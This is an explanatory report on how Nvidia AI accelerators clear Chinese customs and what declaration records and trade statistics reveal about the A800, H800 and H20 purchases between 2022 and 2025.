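# Chinese customs records and port inspections of Nvidia accelerator imports

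## How an Nvidia accelerator clears Chinese customs and what record it leaves

Nvidia, a US company, designs most of the world's accelerators, which are chips, or boards carrying them, built for the parallel arithmetic of training and running AI models. TSMC makes the chips, nearly all in Taiwan, and contract manufacturers mount them on boards and in servers. So every Nvidia accelerator in mainland China came in across a customs border at some point, and the General Administration of Customs had at least a chance to record it. This central agency clears imports, collects import taxes, investigates smuggling and compiles trade statistics. What could Beijing learn from its border records if it wanted to count the Nvidia chips in the country?

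Chinese customs records contain quite a lot about honestly declared chips and much less about the others, and the agency's published figures show almost nothing about either. Two reasons are that the tariff schedule still sorts computers into categories from the mainframe era and that US and Chinese law draw the border in different places.

### The US rules and the chips they cover

US export controls determine which chips a Chinese firm can buy openly. Since October 2022, they have required a licence to send China chips that exceed set performance limits, which have changed several times. The controls cover chips made in Taiwan because US software and equipment are used to make them.

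| Date | US action | Needs a licence for China | Needs none |
|---|---|---|---|
| August to October 2022 | Letter to Nvidia (26 August), then a general rule (7 October) | A100, H100 | A800, H800 |
| 17 October 2023 | New rule based on computing performance | A800 and H800 as well | H20 |
| 9 April 2025 | Letter to Nvidia | H20 as well | |
| July to August 2025 | Washington promises licences, then starts to grant them | H20, licences available | |
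| 13 January 2026 | New rule opens case-by-case review | H200, licences available | |

The 2022 rule applied only to fast chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia cut that rate to 400 on the A800 and H800, which put them outside the rule. The 2023 rule dropped the data-rate test. It multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, and a data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. An H20 does 296 trillion and scores about 2,400. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, so it needed a licence from the day it went on sale, though the chance of getting one changed in January 2026.

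All of these distinctions depend on the model name. Chinese customs holds both specific entries, which might list 800 Nvidia H20 boards, and vague ones, which might list a tonne of computer parts. Only the specific entries would help someone count accelerators.

### From Taiwan to a mainland data centre

In a lawful order, a mainland cloud company might buy several hundred H20 boards under a US licence. The seller flies them from Taiwan to Hong Kong, and a haulier trucks them across the boundary into Shenzhen. The mainland steps follow Order 277, which took effect on 1 May 2025 and replaced three older regulations on declaring, inspecting and correcting. The General Administration of Customs (海关总署) published the order in Chinese as *中华人民共和国海关进出口货物申报管理规定* (2025).

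The first record is the manifest, a list of the cargo with piece counts and weights, which the carrier sends to customs before the truck reaches the crossing. Because the importer plays no part in preparing it, customs can use it to check the importer's declaration. If the importer later declares forty cartons and the manifest lists sixty, software can detect the difference without anyone opening a box.

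The importer then has fourteen days to declare the goods, counted from the day the vehicle declares its entry, and pays a late fee after that. A buyer who wants to clear the goods near the data centre can move them inland under customs control. In that case the fourteen days at the border cover only the transfer papers, and a second fourteen days begin when the goods reach the inland customs office. Few firms shipping expensive hardware want to wait that long. Order 277 lets them declare after the goods have set out but before they arrive, provided that the name, model and quantity are certain and the transport data exist.

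Importers can also use a faster route, the two-step declaration, in which they file a summary first and the full form within the same fourteen days. Goods that meet the conditions can leave after the summary. The older version of the procedure asked for only the first six digits of the tariff code. 海关总署's *公告2025年第44号* (2025) lengthened the code to ten digits and required the specification and model in the summary. Customs therefore receives a model name before the goods leave, which makes it harder to clear accelerators on a vague description. The announcement also has customs set the expected tax against a guarantee that the importer lodges beforehand. Lexis China's *GAC to Implement "Two-Step Declaration" Customs Clearance Model Nationwide* (2025) dates the extension of the revised scheme to every customs office to 16 June 2025.

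Article 8 of Order 277 lists the documents that support a customs declaration: the contract, invoice, packing list, manifest, bill of lading or waybill, the agent's authorisation, and any import licence the goods need. An electronic filer must have these ready, but customs does not always collect them. If customs asks for them, the filer has ten days to produce them. Some of the best evidence about an old shipment, such as a packing list with serial numbers, may therefore be in the importer's files but not in the customs system.

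Most buyers hire a customs agent, a firm that files declarations for them. Article 14 requires the agent to make a "reasonable" review of what the client supplies, including proof of the goods' name, specification and model, use, origin and price, and to check the contract, invoice, packing list and transport papers. An agent that skips the review shares the liability. The article does not require the agent to open a carton, so an agent who receives a consistent set of false papers could pass them on in good faith. If there is real doubt about what the goods are, Article 15 lets the importer ask customs for permission to inspect them or take a sample before declaring.

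Customs then calculates the tax, which for these goods is value-added tax with no duty, and decides whether to inspect the shipment. Software screens declarations against risk rules, and officers physically inspect a minority of shipments, checking the count, brand, model and origin marks against the declaration. Chinese customs already used these inspections for every kind of cargo when, according to press reports, it began targeting Nvidia chips with them in the autumn of 2025. As a rule, nobody can amend a declaration once customs has accepted it, except for reasons such as short deliveries, computer faults and clerical errors. Article 25 removes even those exceptions once customs has ordered a check at the port or suspects smuggling, so an importer who learns of a coming inspection can no longer correct the model number.

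If the papers match the results of any inspection, customs releases the goods to continue to the data centre, and the ordinary border record ends. Customs can still check the firm's books in a post-clearance audit, but the cloud company files no new declaration if it later sells some of the boards to a competitor, scraps them, or leaves them in their boxes.

### Tariff codes and taxes for chips, boards and servers

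A tariff code is a number that classifies goods for tax and statistics. The first six digits come from the international Harmonized System, and each country can add its own. China adds two, as the eight-digit lines in NPC Observer's *Tariff Law Draft Schedule* (2023) show. Customs splits some of these lines into ten-digit codes when a policy covers only some of the goods in a line. 海关总署's *关于执行2026年关税调整方案及有关事宜的公告* (2025) does this for the temporary duty rates of 2026 and for certain import taxes. The agency therefore routinely separates products this way, and it could give accelerators their own code at any time.

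An accelerator can arrive in three forms, and each belongs in a different part of the schedule.

| Form | Likely code | What shares the code | Duty | VAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare chip | 8542.31 | Every processor and controller, down to cheap microcontrollers | 0% | 13% |
| Accelerator board | 8473.30 | Parts and accessories for computers in general | 0% | 13% |
| Server or rack | 8471.41, 8471.49 or 8471.50 | Computers and processing units of all sorts | 0% | 13% |

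The tariff codes for Nvidia accelerators are likely rather than certain, and those for boards are the least certain. MOFCOM, China's commerce ministry, publishes a list of eight-digit tariff lines with their base duties, using the 2023 numbering. It has lines for large, small and micro computers, processing units for each, "other units", and parts. All of these lines carry a zero rate, and none names AI accelerators. An eight-processor AI server therefore has to be classified under categories written with mainframes and minicomputers in mind.

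Chinese rulings do little to settle which classification is right. None of the seventeen decisions in 海关总署's *关于发布2025年商品归类决定的公告* (2025) concerns a chip, a board or a server. An importer who is unsure can ask for an advance ruling on the code, the origin or the elements of customs value before the goods arrive. 海关总署's *中华人民共和国海关预裁定管理暂行办法* (2017), which governs these rulings, lets the applicant ask customs to keep business secrets confidential.

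China and the US share the first six digits of their tariff codes, so US rulings offer a comparison, though they do not bind China. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Cryptocurrency Mining Chips Not Excluded from China Tariffs, CIT Rules* describes a US trade court decision that classified boards, each with a graphics processor and eight gigabytes of memory, as computer parts under 8473.30. For complete machines, U.S. Customs and Border Protection's March 2026 ruling, *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility*, lists 8471.50 for an Nvidia GB300 NVL72, a rack of eighteen trays with four graphics processors in each. A customs officer who counts each machine as one unit would record the rack's seventy-two accelerators as one, and likewise the eight in a common AI server. Quantities under the server codes therefore reveal little about how many accelerators were imported unless the configuration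 is known.

One Chinese code comes closer to singling out powerful machines. HSCIQ's *系统形式报验的高性能数字计算机*, an entry on a private lookup site for Chinese tariff codes, gives a ten-digit code, 8471491010, for "high-performance digital computers" that arrive as complete systems. The test is an adjusted peak performance above 8.0 weighted teraflops. That measure adds up the processors in the machine:

$$\text{APP} = \sum_i w_i R_i$$

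where $R_i$ is the peak speed of processor $i$ in 64-bit arithmetic, in trillions of operations a second, and the weight $w_i$ is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. AI work mostly uses much shorter numbers, and here the test goes astray. An H100 does about 34 trillion 64-bit operations a second, so eight of them contribute about 82 even at the lower weight, ten times the limit. An H20 does about 1 trillion. Eight of those contribute 2.4 at the lower weight and 7.2 at the higher, and whether the whole server passes 8.0 could depend on its central processors. The code would pick up the H100 system and might well miss the H20 system beside it. It exists for another purpose anyway: the licence that HSCIQ attaches to it is China's own dual-use *export* licence.

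The same entry requires importers to declare the brand, model, machine type, configuration and operating system. The product's barcode number is optional, and there is no field for serial numbers. For boards, the nearest comparison is the neighbouring code for parts of other office machines, whose HSCIQ entry, *其他办公室用机器零附件*, also lists use, brand and model among its declaration elements. Bare chips fall under the general rule that the two-step summary must now give the specification and model of all goods. An honest declaration for any of the three forms should therefore carry the name that distinguishes an H20 from an H200, but it will not distinguish one H20 from another.

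With zero duty, the importer owes 13% VAT on the customs value, or RMB 13,000 on a board worth RMB 100,000. A VAT-registered business can normally deduct this from the VAT it collects on its own sales, but it needs the customs payment certificate to do so. For a large cloud company, the tax mostly affects cash flow, and a truthful declaration provides the certificate it needs to recover the money. A small trader who sells for cash, without invoices, doesn't have this incentive to declare.

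### The file on a shipment and the published figures

The form and its papers together make up the declaration record, the non-public entry for one shipment. 海关总署's *进出口货物申报项目录入指南* (2018), a guide to the electronic form, lists 105 fields, 76 of them basic and 29 for inspection and quarantine. Besides the model, quantity and price, the form has fields for the importer, the firm that will finally use the goods if the importer knows it, and the domestic destination. It records where the goods originated separately from where they were shipped. By searching these records for "Nvidia" and a list of model numbers, an analyst inside the agency could build a table of declared accelerators by month, buyer and province. The data would need some cleaning, because people spell model names in many ways and place them within long strings of text, but an ordinary database team could do it.

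The published trade statistics give outsiders monthly totals of value and quantity by tariff code and trading partner, but not the model name or the buyer. Chinese customs counted about 549 billion integrated circuits imported in 2024, worth about $385 billion. A million bare accelerators would be about two in every million of those pieces. The tariff line for processors is narrower, but it still mixes accelerators with the chips in phones and washing machines.

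Boards are harder to count. HSCIQ gives the kilogram as the statutory unit for the neighbouring parts code. If the computer-parts line works the same way, its published quantity is a weight, which doesn't distinguish processors from heatsinks. An outside analyst can divide value by quantity and watch for jumps. If the average server from Taiwan costs ten times what it did the month before, AI machines are a reasonable guess. Estimating the number of chips requires assumptions about price and chips per server, and the estimate changes with both.

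Published import statistics also obscure a chip's route, because they list its place of origin as the trading partner. A Taiwan-made chip that reaches Shenzhen through Hong Kong is counted under Taiwan, although its declaration record lists both places.

### Hong Kong and the bonded zones

Hong Kong is part of China but a separate customs territory under Article 116 of its Basic Law. NPC Observer's copy of the draft tariff lists it among the mainland's outside trading partners, alongside Chile, Pakistan and South Korea, with its own preferential rates. Hong Kong charges no tariff on electronics and has its own customs department, to which importers and exporters submit their own declarations, also within fourteen days. Cargo that only changes planes or trucks there under a single transport contract is generally exempt from declaration.

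The US stopped treating Hong Kong as a separate destination for export controls in December 2020, so shipping a controlled chip there without a licence breaches US rules even if the chip never reaches mainland customs. The chip can sit in a Kwai Chung warehouse for a year and change owners twice before going on to Shenzhen or somewhere else. During that time, mainland customs has no import declaration for it, and a count of chips in mainland China should leave it out.

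Bonded zones create a similar gap on the mainland. These are fenced areas where goods from abroad can be stored or processed before anyone pays import tax. Under 海关总署's *关于修订《中华人民共和国海关进出口货物报关单填制规范》的公告* (2019), a firm inside the zone files a "record list" (备案清单) when goods arrive from abroad and when they enter or leave the zone. When goods pass between the zone and the rest of the country, the firm on the outside files an ordinary declaration. The record list follows the format of the declaration, so it contains the same detail. But a board that enters a zone in March and leaves for a data centre in June can appear in the March list, the June list and the June declaration. Adding up all three records counts the board three times, while using only ordinary declarations misses every board still in the zone.

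Some Chinese factories in bonded zones import accelerators, install them in servers for foreign customers and ship the servers abroad. These accelerators legally count as imports but add nothing lasting to the country's holdings, the stock of working accelerators physically in mainland China. Customs records mark the customs regime of each shipment, so an analyst with access could match the boards coming in with the servers going out. The published totals by code and partner do not allow this, because the accelerators enter as parts and leave inside computers.

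### Two meanings of smuggling

In Washington, chip smuggling means getting controlled chips to China without the licence that US law requires. In this report too, a smuggled chip is one that reached mainland China in breach of US export controls, whatever the Chinese customs record shows. The main US statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows up to twenty years in prison for a wilful breach.

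Article 82 of China's Customs Law, as amended in 2021, defines smuggling as evading customs supervision in order to escape Chinese taxes or get round China's prohibitions and restrictions on imports and exports. The State Council's regulation on customs penalties lists the usual methods: crossing where there is no customs post, or going through one with goods that the importer has hidden, disguised or falsely declared. The definition does not mention US licences. Order 277 requires importers to show the licences that Chinese law demands, but a missing US Commerce Department licence is not a matter for Chinese customs officers.

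Breaching US export controls is not in itself an offence in China, and a smuggled chip can cross the Chinese border in any of three ways. Suppose a trader in Malaysia buys a server with eight H100s, lies to the supplier about where it will run, and sends it on through Hong Kong. The mainland buyer may declare it truthfully, including the brand and model, and pay the VAT. Chinese customs would then have an accurate record of what US prosecutors would call smuggling. The buyer may instead file a misdeclared import, with a false name, model, value, quantity or origin, perhaps describing it as an ordinary server at a tenth of the price. Or the boards may come over in a van as an undeclared import, which leaves no record unless an officer finds them.

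Conversely, a company that imports H20s under a valid US licence may be guilty of smuggling in China if it halves the price on the invoice to save VAT.

The penalty a trader risks by lying to customs depends heavily on whether the lie evades tax. Bringing undeclared accelerators into China in quantity is a serious crime because it evades VAT. Since 2014 the threshold for a criminal smuggling case over ordinary goods has been RMB 100,000 of evaded tax for an individual and RMB 200,000 for a company. At 13% VAT and no duty, those sums correspond to about RMB 770,000 and RMB 1.5 million of undeclared goods. If a board costs RMB 200,000, an individual reaches the threshold with four boards and a company with eight, roughly one server.

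An importer who declares a false model name but the true price still pays the correct tax. As long as China does not restrict the model, the importer has not evaded any tax or restriction that Article 82 covers. The penalty regulation treats the false entry as a breach of customs rules. The fine is RMB 1,000 to 10,000 if the entry affects only the statistics, and up to RMB 30,000 if it disturbs customs supervision. Either fine is small compared with the value of a server worth more than RMB 1 million, and a false name lets a trader keep "H100" out of databases where a US investigator or Nvidia might find it. A count of imported chips would depend on the model field, which Chinese law protects less firmly than the price.

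## The A800 and H800 orders before the October 2023 rule

Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's A800 without a US licence from the autumn of 2022 until 23 October 2023. The more powerful H800 was available for nearly seven months of that period, according to IFP, a US think tank. Buyers of either chip had no obvious reason to give customs a false model name. Few banned chips seem to have entered China at the time. Grunewald and Aird (2023), in *AI chip smuggling into China*, guessed that the number for 2023 was in the hundreds, with a range of up to 5,000. Counts of accelerators from customs declarations should therefore be most accurate for this period, but the public evidence consists almost entirely of orders and revenue.

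### What Nvidia cut and what it kept

SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, explains that the October 2022 rule required a licence only for chips that reached both the data-rate limit and the computing score of 4,800 that the 2023 rule kept. Nvidia could therefore avoid the requirement by lowering either number. Getting an H100 below the score would have meant cutting its computing power by about 70%, so Nvidia slowed the links between chips instead.

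The A800 appeared first. Lee (2022), in *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls*, found Chinese server makers advertising it a month after the October 2022 rule came out. A distributor's specifications listed its transfer rate as 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 600 for the A100. Nvidia told Lee that nobody could reprogram the chip to exceed the limit.

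In March 2023 Nvidia declined to tell Reuters how the H800 differed from the H100, and a single industry source in China put its transfer rate at about half the H100's, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia tweaks flagship chips to skip China's export ban* (2023). Engineers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that trained its models on the H800, later reported in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) that the rate was 400 gigabytes a second, down from 900. They also found that the H800 had less capacity for 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for physics simulations but hardly at all for AI. The lower-precision arithmetic that AI training depends on was unchanged. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates chip sales, therefore counts an H800 as one full H100-equivalent (a unit of computing capacity equal to one H100) and an A800 as about 0.32, the same as an A100.

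How much the slower links slow training depends on how engineers divide a model among chips. In tensor parallelism, several chips share the work of each layer and must exchange partial results at every layer, so slow links leave them idle. In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds several consecutive layers and passes on results only after the last one. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, eight to a server. The company avoided tensor parallelism in training and used pipeline parallelism, with a schedule that let chips calculate while data was in transit. It also put eight fast network cards in every server to make up for some of the speed lost inside the server.

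That took unusually good engineering, and an analyst quoted by Lee in 2022 called the A800 a clear downgrade for data centres that use thousands of chips together. SemiAnalysis judged that both chips performed almost identically to the originals in practice. For an ordinary buyer, the loss of performance was probably somewhere between these two assessments. The best alternative that Nvidia could legally sell was much worse, and the large Chinese internet companies ordered heavily.

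### The $5 billion of orders

On 9 August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips. About $1 billion was for some 100,000 A800s due that year, and $4 billion was for graphics processors due in 2024, according to the Reuters summary in Malay Mail (2023). Reuters described the newspaper's sources as multiple people familiar with the matter, while SMM's *Baidu, Tencent, Ali order $5 billion chips from Nvidia* (2023) attributes the report to two unnamed people close to Nvidia. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the figures. It told Qian (2023), in *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says After Report Chinese Firms*, that internet companies spend billions of dollars a year on data-centre equipment and often order many months ahead.

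The 2023 part of the orders works out at $10,000 a chip. For 2024, the summaries give only a dollar amount, not the models or the number of chips. That $4 billion would buy 400,000 A800s at $10,000 each, or about 133,000 H800s at $30,000 each, the middle of Epoch AI's price range for the H800. Including the 2023 chips, the headline figure could therefore cover anywhere from about 230,000 to 500,000 chips.

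*China's ByteDance Has Gobbled Up $1 Billion of Nvidia GPUs for AI* (Tom's Hardware, 2023) cites an earlier Chinese press report that ByteDance alone ordered about $1 billion of Nvidia chips in 2023, around 100,000 A100s and H800s. This figure can't safely be added to the later total because the two reports may cover some of the same purchases. The average price also looks too low for an order with many H800s.

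The buyers were worried about new US restrictions and wanted to stockpile, according to Data Center Dynamics. Grunewald and Aird cite reports that some orders would take more than half a year to arrive. A chip ordered in August 2023 with that wait would have been due in China in February 2024 at the earliest, and by then Nvidia could no longer send it.

### A thirty-day delay that lasted six days

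On 17 October 2023, Washington announced the new rule, which dropped the data-rate test. In a filing the same day, Nvidia (2023) listed the A800 and H800 among the products that would now need a licence for export to China, along with any server containing them. The requirement also covered buyers elsewhere whose ultimate parent company had its headquarters in China, so a Chinese cloud company could not avoid it by having the chips delivered to a subsidiary in Singapore.

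Nvidia expected a thirty-day grace period before the rule took effect on 17 November. On 23 October, the US government told the company that the controls on its data-centre chips applied immediately, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023), which cited Nvidia's next filing. Nvidia therefore lost the last twenty-five days in which it could have shipped chips to fill existing orders.

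### How much had arrived

The best evidence on deliveries is a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *Nvidia wobbles on fear U.S. export rules could force it to cancel* (Lim, Fortune, 1 November 2023). According to the Journal, Nvidia had already completed its 2023 orders for China and had been trying to ship some of the 2024 orders before mid-November. The Journal valued the 2024 orders alone at more than $5 billion, whereas the Financial Times had given $5 billion for both years. The orders may have grown between August and October, or the two newspapers' sources may have counted different things.

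Nvidia had probably shipped the $1 billion of A800s due in 2023. Some of the larger amount due in 2024 had also shipped early, and the rest was at risk of cancellation. Lim gives no figure for the early shipments and no date for their arrival on the mainland.

Nvidia's data-centre sales to China fell sharply after the ban. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2024 Results* reports that they "declined significantly" because of the licence requirement in the quarter that began on 30 October, a week after the ban. China's share of data-centre revenue had fallen to a mid-single-digit percentage, according to Fortune (2024). On revenue of $18.4 billion, 5% would be about $0.9 billion. Epoch AI puts China's share at 19% while the two chips were legal. If that held in the quarter to 29 October, when data-centre revenue was $14.5 billion, sales to China were about $2.8 billion. The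 difference does not measure the size of the cancelled orders, because a cancelled order never enters revenue and other customers were waiting for the same chips.

Epoch AI has since estimated how many of the chips Nvidia sold. The table gives Epoch's estimates to the nearest hundred, with the 5th to 95th percentile range in brackets.

| Quarter | A800 | H800 |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2022 | 28,100 (21,500 to 36,500) | |
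| January to March 2023 | 29,300 (22,400 to 38,100) | 7,400 (6,000 to 9,300) |
| April to June 2023 | 26,200 (20,100 to 34,300) | 32,300 (26,000 to 39,800) |
| July to September 2023 | 28,400 (21,900 to 37,100) | 56,800 (45,700 to 70,300) |
| October to December 2023 | 9,100 (7,000 to 11,800) | 20,000 (16,100 to 24,800) |
| Total | 121,100 | 116,400 |

Together that is about 237,500 chips, or 155,000 H100-equivalents, and the H800 accounts for three-quarters of the H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives the same totals but takes them from Epoch AI, so it isn't independent confirmation. SemiAnalysis wrote after the 2023 rule that Nvidia had shipped "hundreds of thousands" of the two chips to China, a rough figure that is consistent with the total.

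None of this comes from shipping or customs data. In its methodology, Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's revenue from computing hardware, assigns about 20% of it to the A800 and H800 while they were legal, and divides by an assumed price:

$$N = \frac{R \times s}{p}$$

where $N$ is the number of chips, $R$ the revenue, $s$ the share that went on the model and $p$ its average price. For the H800 the assumed price runs from $25,000 to $35,000, and the same revenue buys 40% more chips at the bottom of that range than at the top. The A800 price rests partly on the Financial Times report, so the estimate is not a fully independent check on it.

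The method is also too coarse to show a last-minute rush. Nvidia's financial quarter ran from the end of July to 29 October, and Epoch AI uses interpolation to spread each financial quarter's chips over calendar quarters. If Nvidia had shipped 20,000 extra H800s in the week after the rule was announced, most of them would appear in the table under July to September.

At Epoch AI's central prices of $12,000 and $30,000, the chips in the table cost $4.9 billion. This is close to the reported $5 billion order only by coincidence, because Epoch AI's total covers every Chinese buyer from late 2022 to the ban, while the newspaper's covers four companies and consists mostly of chips due in 2024. For 2023 alone, Epoch AI's estimate implies about $4.6 billion of purchases, compared with $1 billion in the August report. A forecast of arrivals based on the reported orders would therefore have been far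 too low for 2023 and far too high for the A800s and H800s that could lawfully arrive in 2024.

### What customs would have seen

Customs records begin when goods approach the border, so they don't count orders that never reached mainland China. Suppose an internet company ordered 10,000 A800s in early 2023. By 23 October, a distributor had brought 3,000 into Shenzhen as boards, and another 1,600 had arrived inside 200 finished servers. A further 1,000 had gone to the company's data centre in Singapore, and Nvidia cancelled the remaining 4,400. A newspaper would report 10,000 chips, but the number in mainland China would be 4,600. An analyst could work this out from honest declarations if they knew that each server held eight chips. Adding up the declared quantities would give 3,200, because each server would count as one unit.

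Customs declarations are a more reliable guide to quantities than the contracts that support them. A large order arrives in many shipments, and the importer may use the same contract for 10,000 chips to support each one. An analyst who took quantities from the contracts would therefore count the whole order once per shipment.

The model and date fields would be the most useful. Someone inside the General Administration of Customs could list the A800s and H800s declared each week through the autumn of 2023 and see how many of the 2024 orders came in early, which Nvidia's accounts and the press reports don't show. Importers may have declared some of the chips after 23 October, because goods can wait in Hong Kong or at the border before they are declared. The declared values would also provide invoice prices to replace the ones Epoch AI assumed. As a rough check, $1 billion of imports should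 have produced about $130 million in VAT at 13%.

The importer field is harder to interpret. Lee named Inspur and H3C among the Chinese server makers offering the A800. When such a firm imports boards and builds them into servers for Alibaba, the declaration lists the firm as importer and names Alibaba only if the firm fills in the final-user field. A search for the four internet companies by name could therefore miss many of the chips they received.

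The 4,400 cancelled chips would not appear in customs records or port inspections, so Beijing would have to ask the buyers about them. It would also have to ask about the 1,000 chips in Singapore, which mainland customs never handles. Those chips add to the company's computing capacity but not to the country's holdings.

Resale causes a different problem, because it makes customs records a poor guide to which companies have the chips. In November 2023 TrendForce (2023), a market research firm, expected Chinese companies to keep buying existing stocks of A800s and H800s after the ban, alongside new models such as the H20. Sales within the mainland need no customs declaration, so a server that entered in June 2023 could have had three owners by the following summer, with only the first appearing in the records. Resale within the mainland doesn't affect the national total, since the server is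 still in the country.

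## The H20 purchases of 2024 and 2025

After the US banned the A800 and H800 in October 2023, the strongest Nvidia accelerator that Chinese companies could buy without a licence was the H20, which Nvidia had designed to stay under the new limit. They bought it from 2024 until 9 April 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the imports in that period at almost $18 billion, more than three times what the A800s and H800s had cost. Customs declarations should cover most of these chips, as with the A800 and H800. Outsiders have had to work from reported orders, Nvidia's accounts and published trade statistics, and they often confuse these figures.

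### Why a slow chip sold well

The 2023 rule limited how much arithmetic a chip could do, but not how fast it could read its memory or exchange data with other chips. Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic to about 15% of the H100's and kept or improved the speed of its memory and its links to other chips. The links between H20s run at up to 900 gigabytes a second, according to the Institute for Progress, compared with 400 on the H800. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory and reads it at about 4.0 terabytes a second, compared with 80 gigabytes and 3.35 terabytes a second for the H100.

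Fast memory matters most when a finished model is answering users, which engineers call inference. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip reads the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, and does about two operations with each. If every weight takes up one byte, the time per token is roughly

$$t \approx \max\left(\frac{W}{B},\ \frac{2nW}{C}\right)$$

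where $W$ is the size of the model in bytes, $B$ the memory speed, $C$ the number of operations a second and $n$ the number of users the chip serves at once. Take a model of 70 gigabytes. An H20 reads it in 17.5 milliseconds and an H100 in 21. With one user the arithmetic takes the H20 less than half a millisecond, so memory sets the pace and the H20 is about 20% faster. The Institute for Progress gives the same 20% advantage, which it takes from SemiAnalysis.

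That advantage depends on how many users share the chip. With 100 users, the H20 needs 47 milliseconds for the arithmetic alone, while the H100 still takes 21 milliseconds in total. By this simple formula, the H100 becomes faster at about 45 users. In practice the number is higher, because the chip must also read back each user's conversation, and the H20's faster memory helps with that. The H20 is far slower for training, which is mostly heavy arithmetic.

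### From $16 billion of orders to a licence requirement

Nvidia has not published H20 sales for 2024. In its annual report for fiscal 2025, the year to 26 January 2025, Nvidia (2025) wrote that it had increased production of chips designed for China and that its data-centre revenue there had grown. China's share of all data-centre revenue was still well below its level before October 2023. The Institute for Progress cites estimates that Nvidia made at least a million H20s in 2024. A million would be worth about $12 billion at $12,000 each.

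On 2 April 2025, The Information, a technology news site, reported that Chinese companies had ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of the year. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were the main buyers. *Chinese tech giants boosted Nvidia GPU purchases by 4x to 6x* (Shilov, 2025) and the Institute for Progress repeat the figure, but neither gives the number of sources behind it.

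The buyers had reason to hurry, because press reports said Washington was considering controls on the H20. Shilov suggests that they were trying to beat the AI diffusion rule, a worldwide US licensing scheme due to start in May, but this explanation is weak because Nvidia did not list the H20 among the chips covered by that rule. Demand was also rising. In February Reuters had reported, from unnamed sources, that H20 orders were jumping as Chinese firms adopted DeepSeek's models.

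Some of these orders may have been unlawful even before the H20 needed a licence. A separate US rule bars exports of many ordinary chips for use in a Chinese supercomputer, defined as a system that can perform at least 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations a second within 41,600 cubic feet. The Institute for Progress calculated that about 2,700 H20s would reach that speed and fit easily in the space. The buyers would have had to spread the $16 billion of chips, about 1.3 million of them, over nearly 500 clusters to stay below the limit. The institute thought they would probably build larger clusters, as companies elsewhere do.

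The institute's evidence of an earlier breach is weaker. Tencent's published code mentions using H20s to train its Hunyuan-Large model, but the accompanying instructions cover only fine-tuning, a smaller job that follows the main training. If the institute is right, some H20s entered China with truthful customs papers but in breach of US export controls. A customs officer could not have told these chips from other H20s, because a declaration gives their destination but not the size of the cluster they will join.

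On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence. NPR reported the same day that the Trump administration had backed off a crackdown on the chip after a dinner at Mar-a-Lago. According to Nvidia's quarterly filing, the requirement also applied to any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The 2023 rule had not restricted those features. The requirement covered mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau, as well as companies anywhere with a Chinese parent.

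Nvidia (2025) announced in May that it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the fiscal quarter that began on 27 January, all before the export licence requirement took effect. It could not ship another $2.5 billion that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next. It also took a $4.5 billion charge, $1.9 billion for H20 stock it already held and $2.6 billion for orders it had placed with suppliers.

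The delivered, blocked and expected sales total $15.1 billion, close to the $16 billion of reported orders. If both totals cover the same orders, the buyers received about 30% of what they ordered. The match may be partly coincidental, since some of the $4.6 billion probably filled orders from 2024 and the $8 billion forecast may include chips not yet ordered. But Nvidia could hardly have delivered much more than $4.6 billion of the new orders before the requirement stopped deliveries.

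Washington reversed course in July 2025 and promised licences, then later announced a plan to take 15% of the proceeds. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia had recorded no H20 revenue from China in the quarter ending in late July, and that the US government had still not published a regulation for the 15% payment. Nvidia left the chip out of its forecast for the following quarter, though it thought $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s could ship if "geopolitical" issues were resolved. By then Beijing was discouraging purchases. Nvidia had also sold some H20 stock outside China, so a count of H20s made would overstate the number in China.

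### Orders, revenue and imports

Shilov wrote that Chinese companies had "spent" more than $16 billion on H20s, compared with Nvidia's average revenue from China of about $4.3 billion a quarter in fiscal 2025, which would mean purchases had quadrupled. Nvidia's filing shows revenue from China, including Hong Kong, of $5.5 billion in the quarter to 27 April, about 30% above that average. Orders had risen much faster than shipments, and the licence requirement came before shipments could catch up.

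The annual figure, $17.11 billion for fiscal 2025, covers all Nvidia products, including gaming cards and chips for cars. Until late 2025 the company assigned revenue to countries by the customer's billing address, which can differ from the chips' destination. If a Chinese internet company had its Singapore subsidiary pay for 1,000 H20s and sent them to a data centre in Guizhou, Nvidia would count the revenue under Singapore. Its China revenue would include graphics chips that a laptop maker in Chongqing bought and then exported to Germany in finished laptops.

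In the extreme case, Singapore, Nvidia billed $23.7 billion in fiscal 2025, according to Voronoi (2025), a site for data charts, while goods shipped there made up less than 2% of total revenue. Shilov mentions suspicions that the difference hides smuggling to China. Nvidia says customers use Singapore to centralise invoicing. In its filing for the quarter to April 2025, the company adds that US-based customers placed the orders behind more than 99% of the "controlled" data-centre computing revenue billed there. The chips it lists as controlled include the H100 and H200 but not the H20, so the 99% figure doesn't show how many H20s Nvidia billed to Singapore for Chinese buyers.

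Nvidia later began assigning revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters. *Segment Information*, a note to its fiscal 2026 accounts, recalculates fiscal 2025 revenue on this basis and gives $25.0 billion for China, $7.9 billion more than before. The increase reflects the new method rather than additional chips reaching China, and it suggests that Chinese-owned customers had been paying many of their bills from outside China.

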